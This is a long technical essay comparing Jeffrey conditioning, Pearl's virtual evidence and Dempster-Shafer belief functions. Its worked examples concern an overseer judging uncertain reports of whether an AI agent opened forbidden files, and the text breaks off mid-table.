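Under the alternative, an overseer who has only become less sure whether a breach occurred must also become certain that, if there was no breach, the model is well behaved, though nothing in the log supports that. Raising the probability of E to 1 under this rule would put H at 0.53, whereas hard conditioning gives 0.8. Leitgeb and Pettigrew defend the mismatch by arguing that ruling out possibilities is a different kind of learning from raising a credence to 1. They also consider it an advantage that their rule, unlike Jeffrey's, can raise a credence from zero.

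They don't conclude that Jeffrey's rule is mistaken. If someone must keep the conditional credences fixed and move E to q, only Jeffrey's rule meets both requirements, so considerations of accuracy can't affect the choice. Their theory provides no argument for or against imposing rigidity, and they agree with Bradley that people sometimes should not impose it. The overseer's reason for imposing it has to come from the case itself. An overseer who has learned only about E has no reason to revise their opinion of what a breach would mean, and that seems a better guide than an average of squared errors weighted by credences the overseer has just given up.

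### Trpin's sequences

Trpin presents a problem that arises even when rigidity holds. Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample of bacteria that is either strain A or strain B, and she thinks the two are equally likely. A characteristic appears in 75 percent of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Her sample is strain B, so every part has the characteristic. She inspects 40 different parts, and each inspection leaves her 70 percent certain that the characteristic is there. She applies Jeffrey's rule after each inspection and ends up about 99 percent certain that the sample is strain A.

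Before the first inspection, Freya expected to find the characteristic with probability 0.875, the average of 0.75 and 1. Her new credence of 0.7 is lower, so Jeffrey conditioning shifts her towards strain A, which makes the characteristic less likely. Her credence in strain A rises to 0.6 after the first inspection and 0.67 after the second. It keeps rising because her expectation can never fall below 0.75, which is still above 0.7. Even if she had started 99 percent sure of strain B, two inspections would have brought her down to 53 percent.

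An overseer could make the same mistake. Suppose a model never opens forbidden files, but every day the overseer skims a messy log and is only 75 percent sure that it didn't, so they set the probability of E at 0.25. If each day's behaviour is independent given the model's character, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.3 on the first day, past 0.5 on the sixth and eventually towards 0.6. The overseer then suspends a model that has done nothing wrong, even though they correctly judged each day that it had probably not opened a forbidden file.

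Trpin calls such evidence non-misleading because the person's credence in the truth is always above 0.5. One can object that it is still misleading. Freya's inspections lowered her credence in the characteristic from 0.875 to 0.7, so each counted against the characteristic, and 40 observations against it ought to favour strain A. If her glimpses favoured the characteristic at all, her credence should have risen above 0.875.

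Trpin replies with a case in which the evidence supports the truth. A friend rolls a die that has six blue faces. You are 99 percent sure that the die is a different one, with four blue faces and two red ones, so you expect blue with probability 0.67. The light is dim, so after each roll you are only 70 percent sure that it landed blue. Each look raises your credence in the all-blue die, but only from 0.01 towards a limit of 0.1, however many times your friend rolls.

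The example is correct, but it treats the same q as the same kind of observation each time. Your first look raised blue from 0.67 to 0.7. Once your credence in the all-blue die is near 0.1, you already expect blue with probability 0.7, so you learn nothing from a look that leaves you at 0.7. Leitgeb and Pettigrew, following Marc Lange, argue that the same new credence reflects different experiences when it is reached from different priors. They use this point to defend both their rule and Jeffrey's against complaints about the order of updates. Freya and the overseer therefore go wrong when they write down the same number out of habit, without asking whether the latest look made the event seem more or less likely than before.

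### Where q comes from

The overseer needs a value for q before applying Jeffrey's rule, which provides no way to calculate q or to tell a good value from a bad one. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* describes q as the credence in the event after the evidence has been accommodated, so q must already include the overseer's prior beliefs.

Trpin shows how easily people could leave that out. Two observers see a die land in light so poor that red and blue look equally likely. Beforehand, one was 99.9 percent sure that all its faces were red, and the other was just as sure that they were all blue. If both set q at 0.5 because of how the die looked, Jeffrey's rule makes each abandon a firm opinion after seeing almost nothing. Trpin considers allowing people to ignore an observation that seems too weak to justify such a change. But someone who may set the rule aside whenever they dislike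 the result can never find that it has failed. And if they judge observations by their priors, a badly mistaken prior could block the evidence that would correct it.

After the report R, the overseer's credence in E should be 0.5, and with q set to that value Jeffrey's rule gives 0.467 for H, the same as conditioning on R did. Setting q to 0.9, the accuracy of the source, would be a similar mistake to the previous one, and applying the rule correctly to that wrong input gives 0.733. Because the right q gives the same answer as conditioning on R, an overseer who has the full table of probabilities doesn't need the rule. It is more useful to an overseer who has only a considered judgement about the event, either their own after reading the log or that of a colleague who has seen all the same evidence.

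## Virtual evidence: weighing a report by its strength

Jeffrey's rule requires a credence in the event that already takes the prior into account. In Pearl's method of virtual evidence, the overseer states only how strongly the report supports the event, and the calculation combines this with the prior.

### A node for the report

Pearl designed the method for Bayesian networks, and *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) sets out the steps. In the overseer's case, the network has a node for H with a link to a node for E. The overseer adds a node for the report, links it to E alone, and assigns a probability of 0.9 that the report arrives if E is true and 0.1 if E is false. The report has arrived, so the overseer sets the new node to "true" and conditions as usual.

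Only the ratio of those two probabilities affects the result, so many programs accept the ratio directly and skip the extra node. If the report is L times as probable when E is true as when E is false, then:

new P(H) = [L × P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)] / [L × P(E) + P(not-E)]

Here L is 9. The numerator is 9 × 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.84 and the denominator is 9 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8, so credence in H becomes 0.84 / 1.8 ≈ 0.467. Credence in E is 0.5, as before.

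Because only the ratio matters, very different sources can produce equally strong reports. A lax monitor that catches 9 percent of breaches and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other occasions also has a ratio of 9 to 1, but its silence is much weaker evidence. Credence in E falls from 0.1 to 0.012 when the original source files nothing, but only to 0.093 when the lax monitor files nothing. An overseer who knows the ratio for reports but not the underlying error rates can't tell how much a week without reports should lower credence in E.

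The method also works for impressions that nobody can put into words. After skimming a messy log, an overseer may judge that what they saw was about nine times as likely with a breach as without one. This is harder than it sounds, because they have to set aside how likely they already thought a breach was.

### Why Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer

Both rules put H at 0.467 after the report, and a short derivation shows why. Among the cases in which the report arrives, the law of total probability gives:

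P(H given R) = P(E given R) × P(H given E and R) + P(not-E given R) × P(H given not-E and R)

If R bears on H only through E, then R adds nothing about H for someone who already knows whether E is true. So P(H given E and R) equals P(H given E), and the same goes for not-E. Substituting these gives:

P(H given R) = P(E given R) × P(H given E) + P(not-E given R) × P(H given not-E)

This is Jeffrey's rule with q set to P(E given R). Virtual evidence gives the same result as conditioning on R, so an overseer can choose between the methods based on which numbers they have.

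Virtual evidence also depends on the "only through E" condition, because the new node is linked only to E. In the last section's altered example, where false reports were more common about badly behaved models, the ratio for E is about 7.1. Entering it gives 0.427 for H, the same wrong answer as Jeffrey's rule. Linking the report to H as well and entering a likelihood for each of the four combinations of H and E gives the correct 0.529.

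A report that describes how the agent got in needs similar care because, as Yablo argues, learning how a claim came to be true can change what it supports. Suppose the report describes a deliberate workaround, and the probability of receiving it is 0.9 after a workaround and 0.1 otherwise, including after a breach through a badly configured folder. Credence in E rises to only 0.451, because the report is poor evidence of a configuration fault, but credence in H rises to 0.493, higher than after the vaguer report. Someone who compared only the two credences in E would wrongly conclude that the detailed report is weaker evidence about the model.

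### Putting accuracy in place of credence

An overseer who sets q to 0.9, the source's accuracy, puts H at 0.733 instead of 0.467. With a suspension threshold of 0.5, this common error leads them to suspend an agent they should have left running.

An overseer can catch this error by comparing the breach rate their updates imply with their prior. The source files a report on 18 percent of occasions, so an overseer who moves to 0.9 after every report must expect breaches on at least 0.18 × 0.9 = 16.2 percent of occasions. That contradicts their prior of 10 percent, whatever the source's error rates are.

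In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood prove the general condition behind this check. Jeffrey's rule is consistent with a person's existing model only if some set of likelihoods, combined with the prior, would produce the new credences. Those credences, averaged over everything the source might send, must therefore equal the prior. When the condition fails, Munk and colleagues suggest revising the model or looking for better evidence. In this case, either breaches are more common than the overseer thought, or 0.9 should not be treated as a new credence.

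The proportion of sources that agree is another poor substitute for q. Suppose three independent monitors, each as good as the original source, check the same occasion, and two report a breach while one reports none. Their ratios are 9, 9 and 1/9, which multiply to 9, so credence in E should be 0.5. An overseer who instead sets q to 0.667, because two-thirds of the monitors reported a breach, gets 0.578 for H. If twenty of thirty such monitors reported a breach, the proportion would be the same, but the combined ratio would be 9 to the power of 10 and E would be practically certain.

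### A test result read in the dark

In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, Bart Jacobs gives an example in which the two methods seem to disagree. One percent of people have a disease. A test is positive for 90 percent of those who have it and for 5 percent of those who don't. Someone reads a result in the dark and is 80 percent sure it is positive.

The probability of disease would be about 15 percent after a clear positive result and about 0.1 percent after a clear negative one. Jeffrey's rule averages these with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives about 12 percent.

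Pearl's method treats 0.8 and 0.2 as likelihoods, the probabilities of getting this impression from a positive and from a negative result. For a person with the disease, the probability of the impression is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For a person without it, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. The odds of disease go from 1 to 99 to 0.74 to 22.77, a probability of about 3 percent.

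Fewer than 6 percent of tests come out positive, so in Pearl's calculation a ratio of 4 to 1 raises the probability of a positive result to only about 20 percent. If the reader had already allowed for the rarity of positive results and was still 80 percent sure that this one was positive, Pearl's calculation wrongly makes a negative result more likely. If the reader meant only that the marks on the page looked four times more like a positive than a negative, Jeffrey's calculation leaves out how rare positives are.

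Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting one's beliefs to fit a new state of affairs, and Pearl's as improving them with further evidence. He admits that this guidance is vague. I find it more useful to know, as he also observes, that Jeffrey's rule changes nothing when the input matches what a person already expected, while Pearl's method changes nothing when the likelihoods are equal. This suggests asking anyone who supplies a number what they would have written if they had learned nothing. A reader who answers "50 percent" is supplying likelihoods, while one who answers "about 6 percent, the usual rate" is supplying a credence. If we confuse the two, we can mistake ignorance for evidence. For example, if a reader who saw nothing writes "50 percent" and we treat it as a credence, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of disease from 1 percent to nearly 8.

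Pearl's method and Jeffrey's rule sometimes give similar answers. In *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025) describe an illness that a third of people have and a test that is positive for 75 percent of ill people and 50 percent of healthy ones. If an unclear result counts as positive with 75 percent certainty, Pearl's method puts the probability of illness at 38.5 percent and Jeffrey's rule puts it at 37.1 percent. The answers are close because a positive result was already 58 percent likely, so Pearl's ratio of 3 to 1 raises its probability to 81 percent, not far from the 75 percent that Jeffrey's rule uses. Incidents are usually rare, so the overseer's case is more like Jacobs's.

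Di Lavore and colleagues trace the disagreement to when each calculation rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Pearl's method multiplies everything together and rescales once at the end. Jeffrey's rule rescales separately for a positive and a negative result, then averages the two.

### Converting one input into the other

In *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) compare Jeffrey's and Pearl's methods on the same questions, including how people should specify uncertain evidence and whether the order of revisions should matter. They conclude, in the later journal version quoted by Jacobs, that the methods need different inputs. Jeffrey's method needs the effect of the evidence on someone's beliefs, which depends on what they believed before, while Pearl's needs only the strength of the evidence.

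Dividing the new credences in E and not-E by the old ones gives the two sides of the likelihood ratio. If credence in E moves from 0.1 to 0.9, credence in not-E moves from 0.9 to 0.1, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.9, or 81 to 1. Peng and colleagues cite Chan and Darwiche's proof that Pearl's method, with this ratio, gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule. In the other direction, multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds, which convert to the new credence.

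| What the overseer receives | Likelihood ratio for E | New credence in E | New credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I couldn't tell" | 1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A report from a source with error rates of 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| A colleague's considered credence of 0.9 | 81 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.733 |

One can also make the accuracy error in reverse, by entering a colleague's considered 0.9 as a ratio of 9 to 1. The colleague's figure already accounts for the rarity of breaches, so the calculation counts that rarity twice and gives E a probability of 0.5. Peng and colleagues come close to recommending this. Their account of virtual evidence takes a person's probability p that a claim is due to the event and converts it into a ratio of p to 1 − p. By their own conversion formula, that is correct only if the event's prior probability was 0.5.

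According to Munk and colleagues, most earlier comparisons of the two methods avoided saying when to use each. They propose choosing by the literal form of the evidence, using Jeffrey's rule when it arrives as a probability distribution over the event and virtual evidence when it arrives as likelihoods. They intend this for common cases and don't claim that it is a fundamental truth.

Two of their examples show how similar the inputs can look. A student times a ball falling one metre at 0.43 seconds, with an error of 0.025 seconds, to estimate gravity. The error describes how the student's reaction time scatters readings around the true time, so it is a likelihood. Astronomers studying a distant planet often first fit a model to the dimming of its star, then report an estimated time, with an error, for each time the planet crosses in front of the star. This error describes how uncertain they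 are about the true time after fitting the model, so it calls for Jeffrey's rule. In a simulation based on the planet Kepler-90g, treating those times as likelihoods gave a significantly different estimate of the orbital period. Munk and colleagues suspect that physicists often use virtual evidence when they should use Jeffrey's rule.

A monitor's alarm with known error rates resembles the stopwatch reading, while an analyst's written finding resembles the astronomers' estimated times.

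### When the order of updates matters

Under Jeffrey's rule, each new credence in E replaces the one before it, so the order of reports matters. Suppose an overseer sets the credence in E to 0.5 after reading a log and then to 0.9 after talking to a colleague. The credence in H ends at 0.733. If the order is reversed, E ends at 0.5 and H at 0.467. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their order makes no difference. Two independent reports, each with a ratio of 9, raise the odds on E from 1:9 to 1:1 and then to 9:1, which is a credence of 0.9.

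Order also matters when the inputs concern different questions, such as when one colleague gives a credence of 0.5 in E and another gives 0.3 in H.

| Order of updates | Final credence in E | Final credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| E to 0.5, then H to 0.3 | 0.388 | 0.3 |
| H to 0.3, then E to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.541 |

In both rows, the later update changes the credence set by the earlier one. When inputs must stay fixed, Peng and colleagues use iterative proportional fitting, which applies Jeffrey's rule to each input in turn and repeats until the credences satisfy both. That would leave E at 0.5 and H at 0.3 in either order. The procedure suits figures that nobody may revise, but a colleague's opinion is usually open to revision.

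Many philosophers thought this dependence on order was a defect, since the same information ought to lead to the same beliefs. In 1978 Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule to remove it. In his version, each experience comes with a number that measures how strongly it favours E, and the update multiplies the odds on E by a factor that depends only on that number. The number is a likelihood ratio on a logarithmic scale, and the order of the updates no longer matters because the factors can be multiplied in any order.

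Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's version lets someone become certain by repeating the same glance. Suppose a quick look at a blurred page of the log favours a breach by 2 to 1. Ten identical looks would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise credence in E from 0.1 to 0.991, though the overseer would have learned almost nothing after the first.

Each ratio must measure what a look adds to the previous ones, and another look at the same page adds very little. Likewise, an overseer using Pearl's method can multiply the ratios of reports only if the reports are independent given E. If two colleagues forward the same alert, the overseer has one report, and the second copy has a ratio of 1 to 1.

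In 2000, Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's original rule by arguing that reversing the order of the inputs doesn't reverse the order of the experiences behind them (summarised in Cassell's *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, 2019). By the conversion formula, if an overseer moves from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, each experience favours a breach by 9 to 1. If the overseer instead moves from 0.1 to 0.9 and then to 0.5, the first experience favours a breach by 81 to 1 and the second counts against it by 9 to 1. The overseer has learned different things in the two cases, and so should end up with different beliefs. Similarly, the colleague's 0.3 for H is evidence for H if the overseer's credence is still 0.2, but against it if the log has already raised that credence to 0.467.

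Carl Wagner's 2002 theorem generalizes this point. Wagner measures what someone learns by the Bayes factor, the new odds divided by the old odds. If learning the same thing means having the same Bayes factors, rather than the same new credences, then Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order, even when they concern different partitions.

Cassell argues that Lange's reply fails as a general defence of Jeffrey's rule. If reversing the inputs does not reverse the experiences, Cassell argues, then the inputs are defective in a way that those of ordinary conditioning are not. The rule is then at fault either because its inputs don't commute or because it takes the wrong kind of input. Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, similarly hold that soft evidence is not objective data and has meaning only relative to a person's current beliefs, but they don't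 treat this as a criticism.

How serious this is depends on who will use the number. An overseer working alone knows what they believed a minute ago, so a new credence of 0.9 is enough for them. Someone who finds "0.9" in an incident file a month later can't tell whether the evidence was strong or the writer was already suspicious. Recording the ratio, or the credences before and after, would solve that problem but not Jonathan Weisberg's dilemma, which is a conflict between the idea that the order of updates shouldn't matter and the idea that background beliefs should affect how much an experience counts.

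### Does anyone need soft updating?

Jeffrey thought so, because people often can't find a sentence they are prepared to condition on. One response is to add facts about the overseer's own opinions to the set of possibilities, so that the overseer can condition on "after reading the log, my credence in E is 0.9". The derivation given earlier works with this sentence in place of R. If the overseer trusts their own reading enough to have a credence of 0.9 in E given this sentence, and the sentence bears on H only through E, ordinary conditioning gives H a credence of 0.733, the same as Jeffrey's rule.

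Overseers can also use the larger set of possibilities to question their own judgement. Suppose that in past cases where this overseer felt 90 percent sure of a breach, one had occurred only 60 percent of the time. Conditioning on the sentence should then put E at 0.6 and H at 0.533. But the approach requires credences about one's own future credences, which few people have. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* challenges an argument of this kind, which it attributes to Graves, and proposes keeping the original possibilities and expressing the evidence as likelihood ratios.

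The online discussion *Virtual evidence requires probability functions to take arguments which aren't part of the event space* raises a related worry. If the overseer never had a credence in "the log gives me this impression", it is unclear what the likelihoods are probabilities of. One participant replies that the usual mathematical spaces are large enough to contain a suitable event. Another accepts that the likelihoods come from outside the person's existing probabilities, but regards this as the method's distinctive feature and as compatible with Bayes.

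An overseer with a filed report can avoid the dispute. Jeffrey wrote that "the senses are not telegraph lines", meaning that people don't receive sentences from the world to condition on. Through a reporting channel, though, an overseer receives almost exactly that. The arrival of the report's text is a proposition, and the overseer can ask how much more probable it would be if the agent had opened the files than if it hadn't. They needn't have foreseen the wording. Any particular wording is very improbable in both cases, but only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Jeffrey's argument still applies to what overseers pick up in other ways, such as the hesitation in a colleague's voice when asked whether anyone checked the log.

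## Dempster-Shafer theory: support, ignorance and combination

The report's ratio of 9 to 1 depended on the overseer's assumption that an unsound source files a report half the time, and the overseer also needed a prior of 0.1 for the event to turn that ratio into a credence. An overseer may have no good grounds for either figure. Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, lets them start from their trust in the source alone. The statistician Arthur Dempster set out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

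### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function divides one unit of support among sets of possibilities. Unlike a probability distribution, it can assign support to a set as a whole without dividing it among the set's members. Mass on the set of all possibilities represents ignorance, because that set rules nothing out.

In the overseer's case, the source is sound with probability 0.8. If it is sound, its report guarantees that the agent opened the files. If it is unsound, the overseer learns nothing from the report. The mass function therefore assigns 0.8 to E and 0.2 to "don't know". It assigns 0 to not-E, because doubt about the source is not evidence that the agent didn't open the files.

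Two totals summarise the support for any claim A:

belief in A = total mass on the sets that imply A

plausibility of A = total mass on the sets that do not contradict A = 1 − belief in not-A

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| E: the agent opened the files | 0.8 | 1 |
| Not-E: the agent did not open them | 0 | 0.2 |

Before the report arrived, all the mass was on "don't know", so both claims had a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A belief of 0 means that nothing supports the claim, not that the claim is false.

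Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, illustrate the appeal of mass functions with a patient whose jaundice has one of four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. A doctor with no evidence might give each cause a probability of 0.25, but so might a doctor with excellent evidence that the four are equally common. With a mass function, the uninformed doctor can instead assign all the mass to "don't know". If a test then supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6, the doctor gives 0.6 to that pair and leaves 0.4 on "don't know". A probability of 0.6 for the pair would require giving the other two causes a probability of 0.4, though the test found nothing in their favour.

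*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence proves it. This differs from credence, though the two are easy to confuse. The report proves that the agent opened the files only if the source is sound, so belief in E is 0.8. The agent may also have opened them when the source was unsound, a possibility that belief excludes and plausibility counts in full.

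### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions that come from independent evidence. Multiply each mass in one by each mass in the other, and give the product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the two pieces of support contradict each other, and the product is removed. Then rescale what remains so that it adds up to 1:

combined mass on A = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C), over every B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

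Here K is the total of the contradictory products. Suppose two independent sources, each sound with probability 0.8, both report the breach.

| | Second report: E (0.8) | Second report: don't know (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First report: E (0.8) | E: 0.64 | E: 0.16 |
| First report: don't know (0.2) | E: 0.16 | Don't know: 0.04 |

The two sources don't contradict each other, so belief in E is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.96. The evidence fails to prove the breach only if both sources are unsound, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Gordon and Shortliffe trace this special case to Jakob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* appeared in 1713.

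Bayes' theorem gives a credence of 0.9 after the same two reports if the prior was 0.1, and 0.45 if the prior was 0.01. Dempster-Shafer belief is 0.96 in both cases. An overseer who treats belief as a probability will therefore make the largest errors about the rarest incidents.

The methods also differ when sources disagree. If one source reports a breach and an equally good one reports that there was none, the contradictory product is 0.64. Dempster's rule discards this product and rescales the rest, giving 0.444 to E, 0.444 to not-E and 0.111 to "don't know". Under Bayes' theorem, the two reports cancel out and credence in E returns to 0.1.

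Dempster's rule is most useful when each piece of evidence only narrows the possibilities. In the jaundice example, a second test counts against hepatitis, supporting the set of the other three causes to degree 0.7. Combining the two tests gives cirrhosis a support of 0.42, though neither test supports cirrhosis alone. A third test then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. The products for contradictory combinations now total 0.56. After these are discarded and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1, hepatitis has a support of 0.545 and cirrhosis 0.191.

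### Adding the prior

An overseer who does have a prior can enter it as a mass function with nothing on "don't know": 0.1 on E and 0.9 on not-E. Combining it with one report gives four products:

- 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for E
- 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for E
- 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for not-E
- 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is contradictory

The first three add up to 0.28, of which E has 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 0.28 gives E a probability of 0.357, whereas Bayes' theorem gave 0.5. Credence in H therefore becomes 0.371 instead of 0.467.

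Pearl's work helps explain the gap. When one of the two mass functions is an ordinary probability, Dempster's rule matches Bayes' theorem with plausibilities in place of likelihoods. The report gives E a plausibility of 1 and not-E a plausibility of 0.2, a ratio of 5 to 1, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9, a probability of 0.357. In general, support of degree p for a claim works as a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p).

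A ratio of 5 to 1 would be correct if an unsound source always filed this report. The report's probability would then be 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. The running example assumes that an unsound source files it only half the time.

| Probability that an unsound source files this report | Likelihood ratio for E | Credence in E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
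| 0.1 | 41 | 0.82 |
| 0 | No limit | 1 |

Dempster's rule makes inconsistent assumptions about an unsound source, though its use of the weakest ratio in the table may look prudent. It assumes that such a source was certain to report a breach if it reported one, and certain to deny a breach if it denied one, but both can't be true. After a denial, the rule lowers the probability of E to 0.022. In the running example, the source reports a breach on 18 percent of occasions and denies one on 82 percent, so the average result is 0.18 × 0.357 + 0.82 × 0.022, or about 0.082. As the last section showed, the average should equal the prior of 0.1.

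### Kyburg's intervals

An overseer who doesn't know how an unsound source behaves could treat every row of that table as possible. Their credence in E would then be an interval from 0.357 to 1, while Dempster's rule gives only the lower end of that interval.

Kyburg proved more generally, in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, that the interval from belief to plausibility under Dempster's rule always lies within the range of probabilities obtained by conditioning every distribution that fits the original masses. The interval can be much narrower than that range.

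The extra precision comes from assumptions that the overseer may not realize they are making. In one of Kyburg's examples, 70 percent of the soft berries in an area are good to eat, and so are 60 percent of the red ones. Dempster's rule gives a soft red berry a 0.78 chance of being good. The figures alone allow anything from 0 to 1, since every soft red berry might be poisonous. The 0.78 follows if half of all berries are good and softness and redness are independent among the good berries and among the bad ones. Kyburg finds 0.78 intuitively appealing, but anyone who relies on it should check those conditions.

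The difference can also affect whether you should take a bet. Kyburg describes an urn of black and white iron balls, some of them magnetised, for which you have partial statistics. Dempster's rule puts the probability that a white ball is magnetised at exactly 0.8, while the wider method gives 0.67 to 0.8. (The article prints 0.5 for the lower figure, but the masses in its table give 0.67.) Suppose a ticket costs 75 cents and pays a dollar if a white ball turns out to be magnetised. Under Dempster's rule you must buy it, while the wider interval permits either choice. Kyburg doubts that a rule for updating should settle this, and notes that many people prefer to keep principles of evidence separate from principles of decision.

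Kyburg also proved that every belief function corresponds to a set of ordinary probability functions, but not every such set corresponds to a belief function. Overseers can therefore express their ignorance by reporting a range of probabilities, without adopting Dempster's rule.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), a technical note from Australia's defence research organisation, retells it. One doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule keeps only its product, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and rescales it to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

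The problem comes mostly from the zeros. The first doctor gave no support to concussion and the second gave none to meningitis, so if both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Multiplying ordinary likelihoods with the same zeros would give the same answer. The unreasonable step is treating two doctors who disagree this sharply as infallible.

Discounting removes that assumption. It multiplies all of a source's masses by the source's reliability, r, and moves the remaining 1 − r to "don't know". For example, the overseer's mass function for the report is full support for E, discounted to 0.8. At a reliability of 0.9, the first doctor has 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on "don't know", and the second doctor's figures change in the same way. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.469 each, a tumour 0.010 and "don't know" 0.053. Even a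 slight doubt about the doctors is enough to avoid the absurd result, since at a reliability of 0.99 meningitis and concussion get 0.49 each and a tumour gets only 0.015.

Other rules change what happens to the contradictory products.

| Rule | What happens to the doctors' original figures |
|---|---|
| Dempster's | A tumour gets 1 |
| Smets's unnormalised rule | A tumour gets 0.0001; 0.9999 stays on "contradiction" |
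| Yager's | A tumour gets 0.0001; "don't know" gets 0.9999 |
| The disjunctive rule | "Meningitis or concussion" gets 0.9801; most of the rest goes to pairs that include a tumour |

Philippe Smets's rule skips the rescaling and leaves the contradictory mass on the empty set, which contains no possibilities. A large mass there, which rescaling would hide, can mean that the true answer is missing from the list of possibilities. If one monitor reports a deliberate workaround, another reports a badly configured folder, and combining the reports puts 0.9 on the empty set, an overseer should consider a third explanation before choosing between the two.

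Yager's rule treats contradiction as ignorance, but with three or more sources the result can depend on which two the overseer combines first. The disjunctive rule assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets instead of their overlap. Denœux notes in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies* (2007) that this rule suits someone who thinks at least one source is reliable but doesn't know which.

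Discounting a source requires an estimate of its reliability. In *Reliability estimation based on conflict for evidential database enrichment*, Chebbah, Ben Yaghlane and Martin base this estimate on how much sources disagree. They measured the distance between the mass functions of three programs that classify aircraft from radar data, using 250 readings, and assigned lower reliability to programs whose mass functions were further from the others. The estimates depend heavily on a parameter in the formula. Raising the parameter from 0.5 to 2 raises one program's estimated reliability from 0.20 to 0.95. They judge the method mainly by whether the sources agree more after discounting, which does not show whether the programs identify more aircraft correctly. Three monitors with the same fault would agree perfectly and seem reliable. An overseer would do better to compare a source's past reports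 with incidents that someone has checked.

### Reports that share evidence

Dempster's rule counts the same evidence twice if the overseer enters it twice. If two colleagues forward one alert and the overseer treats the messages as independent reports, belief in E rises from 0.8 to 0.96. A Bayesian can model a shared source explicitly, but that requires knowing what the reports share.

Denœux's cautious rule is for people who know that their evidence overlaps but can't describe how. When a report supports only E, Denœux calls the mass it leaves on "don't know" its weight. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights, so two reports with weight 0.2 combine to 0.04. The cautious rule keeps the smaller weight, so the result stays at 0.2 and belief in E stays at 0.8 however many times the alert arrives.

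Suppose two colleagues have read the same alert, which has a weight of 0.2. The first has also seen a log with a weight of 0.5, and the second has interviewed a user, whose account has a weight of 0.4. The three items are independent and all support E. The first colleague's combined weight is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second's is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

| Method | Weight left on "don't know" | Belief in E |
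|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule on the colleagues' conclusions | 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 | 0.992 |
| Cautious rule on the colleagues' conclusions | The smaller of 0.1 and 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Dempster's rule on the three separate items | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.96 |

The cautious rule correctly counts the alert once, but leaves out the log because the interview is stronger. Asking the colleagues what they relied on and combining the separate items gives the best answer.

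For more complicated mass functions, the cautious rule compares a weight for each set of possibilities, and Denœux gives an example in which its result is more committed than the result of multiplying. The rule also requires every source to assign some mass to "don't know". An ordinary prior of 0.1 and 0.9 assigns none, so the overseer would have to discount it slightly first.

### Jeffrey's rule for belief functions

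Jeffrey's rule requires new credences over a partition, but evidence may leave part of its support uncommitted among the partition's cells. Shafer, Smets, and Dubois and Prade each extended the rule to cover this case, and they disagree about what should happen to the old beliefs about the partition.

Shafer proposed that Dempster's rule already generalizes Jeffrey's rule to belief functions. Smets (1993), in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions*, reports Shafer's argument that combining old beliefs with new evidence about a partition leaves the beliefs conditional on each member unchanged, a property called rigidity. Smets replies that Jeffrey also wanted the new opinion about the partition to survive the update, and under Dempster's rule it doesn't. Dempster's rule treats the new input as virtual evidence, so if the overseer's prior for E is 0.1 and the input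 is 0.9 for E and 0.1 for not-E, the result is 0.5 rather than 0.9.

Smets therefore requires the updated beliefs about E to equal the new ones, and then divides each new mass among the finer possibilities in proportion to the old beliefs. He offers two versions. One finds the proportions by Dempster's rule. The other, the geometric version, counts only old support that already implied the partition member in question. Dubois and Prade (1991), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, point out that geometric conditioning gives no answer when belief in the new evidence was 0. An overseer who starts with all the mass on "don't know" could never use it to learn that a breach had happened.

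Dubois and Prade instead condition the old beliefs on each set that the new evidence supports, then average the results, weighting each by the mass that the new evidence gives the set.

| New evidence, with a prior of 0.1 for E | Shafer | Smets | Dubois and Prade |
|---|---|---|---|
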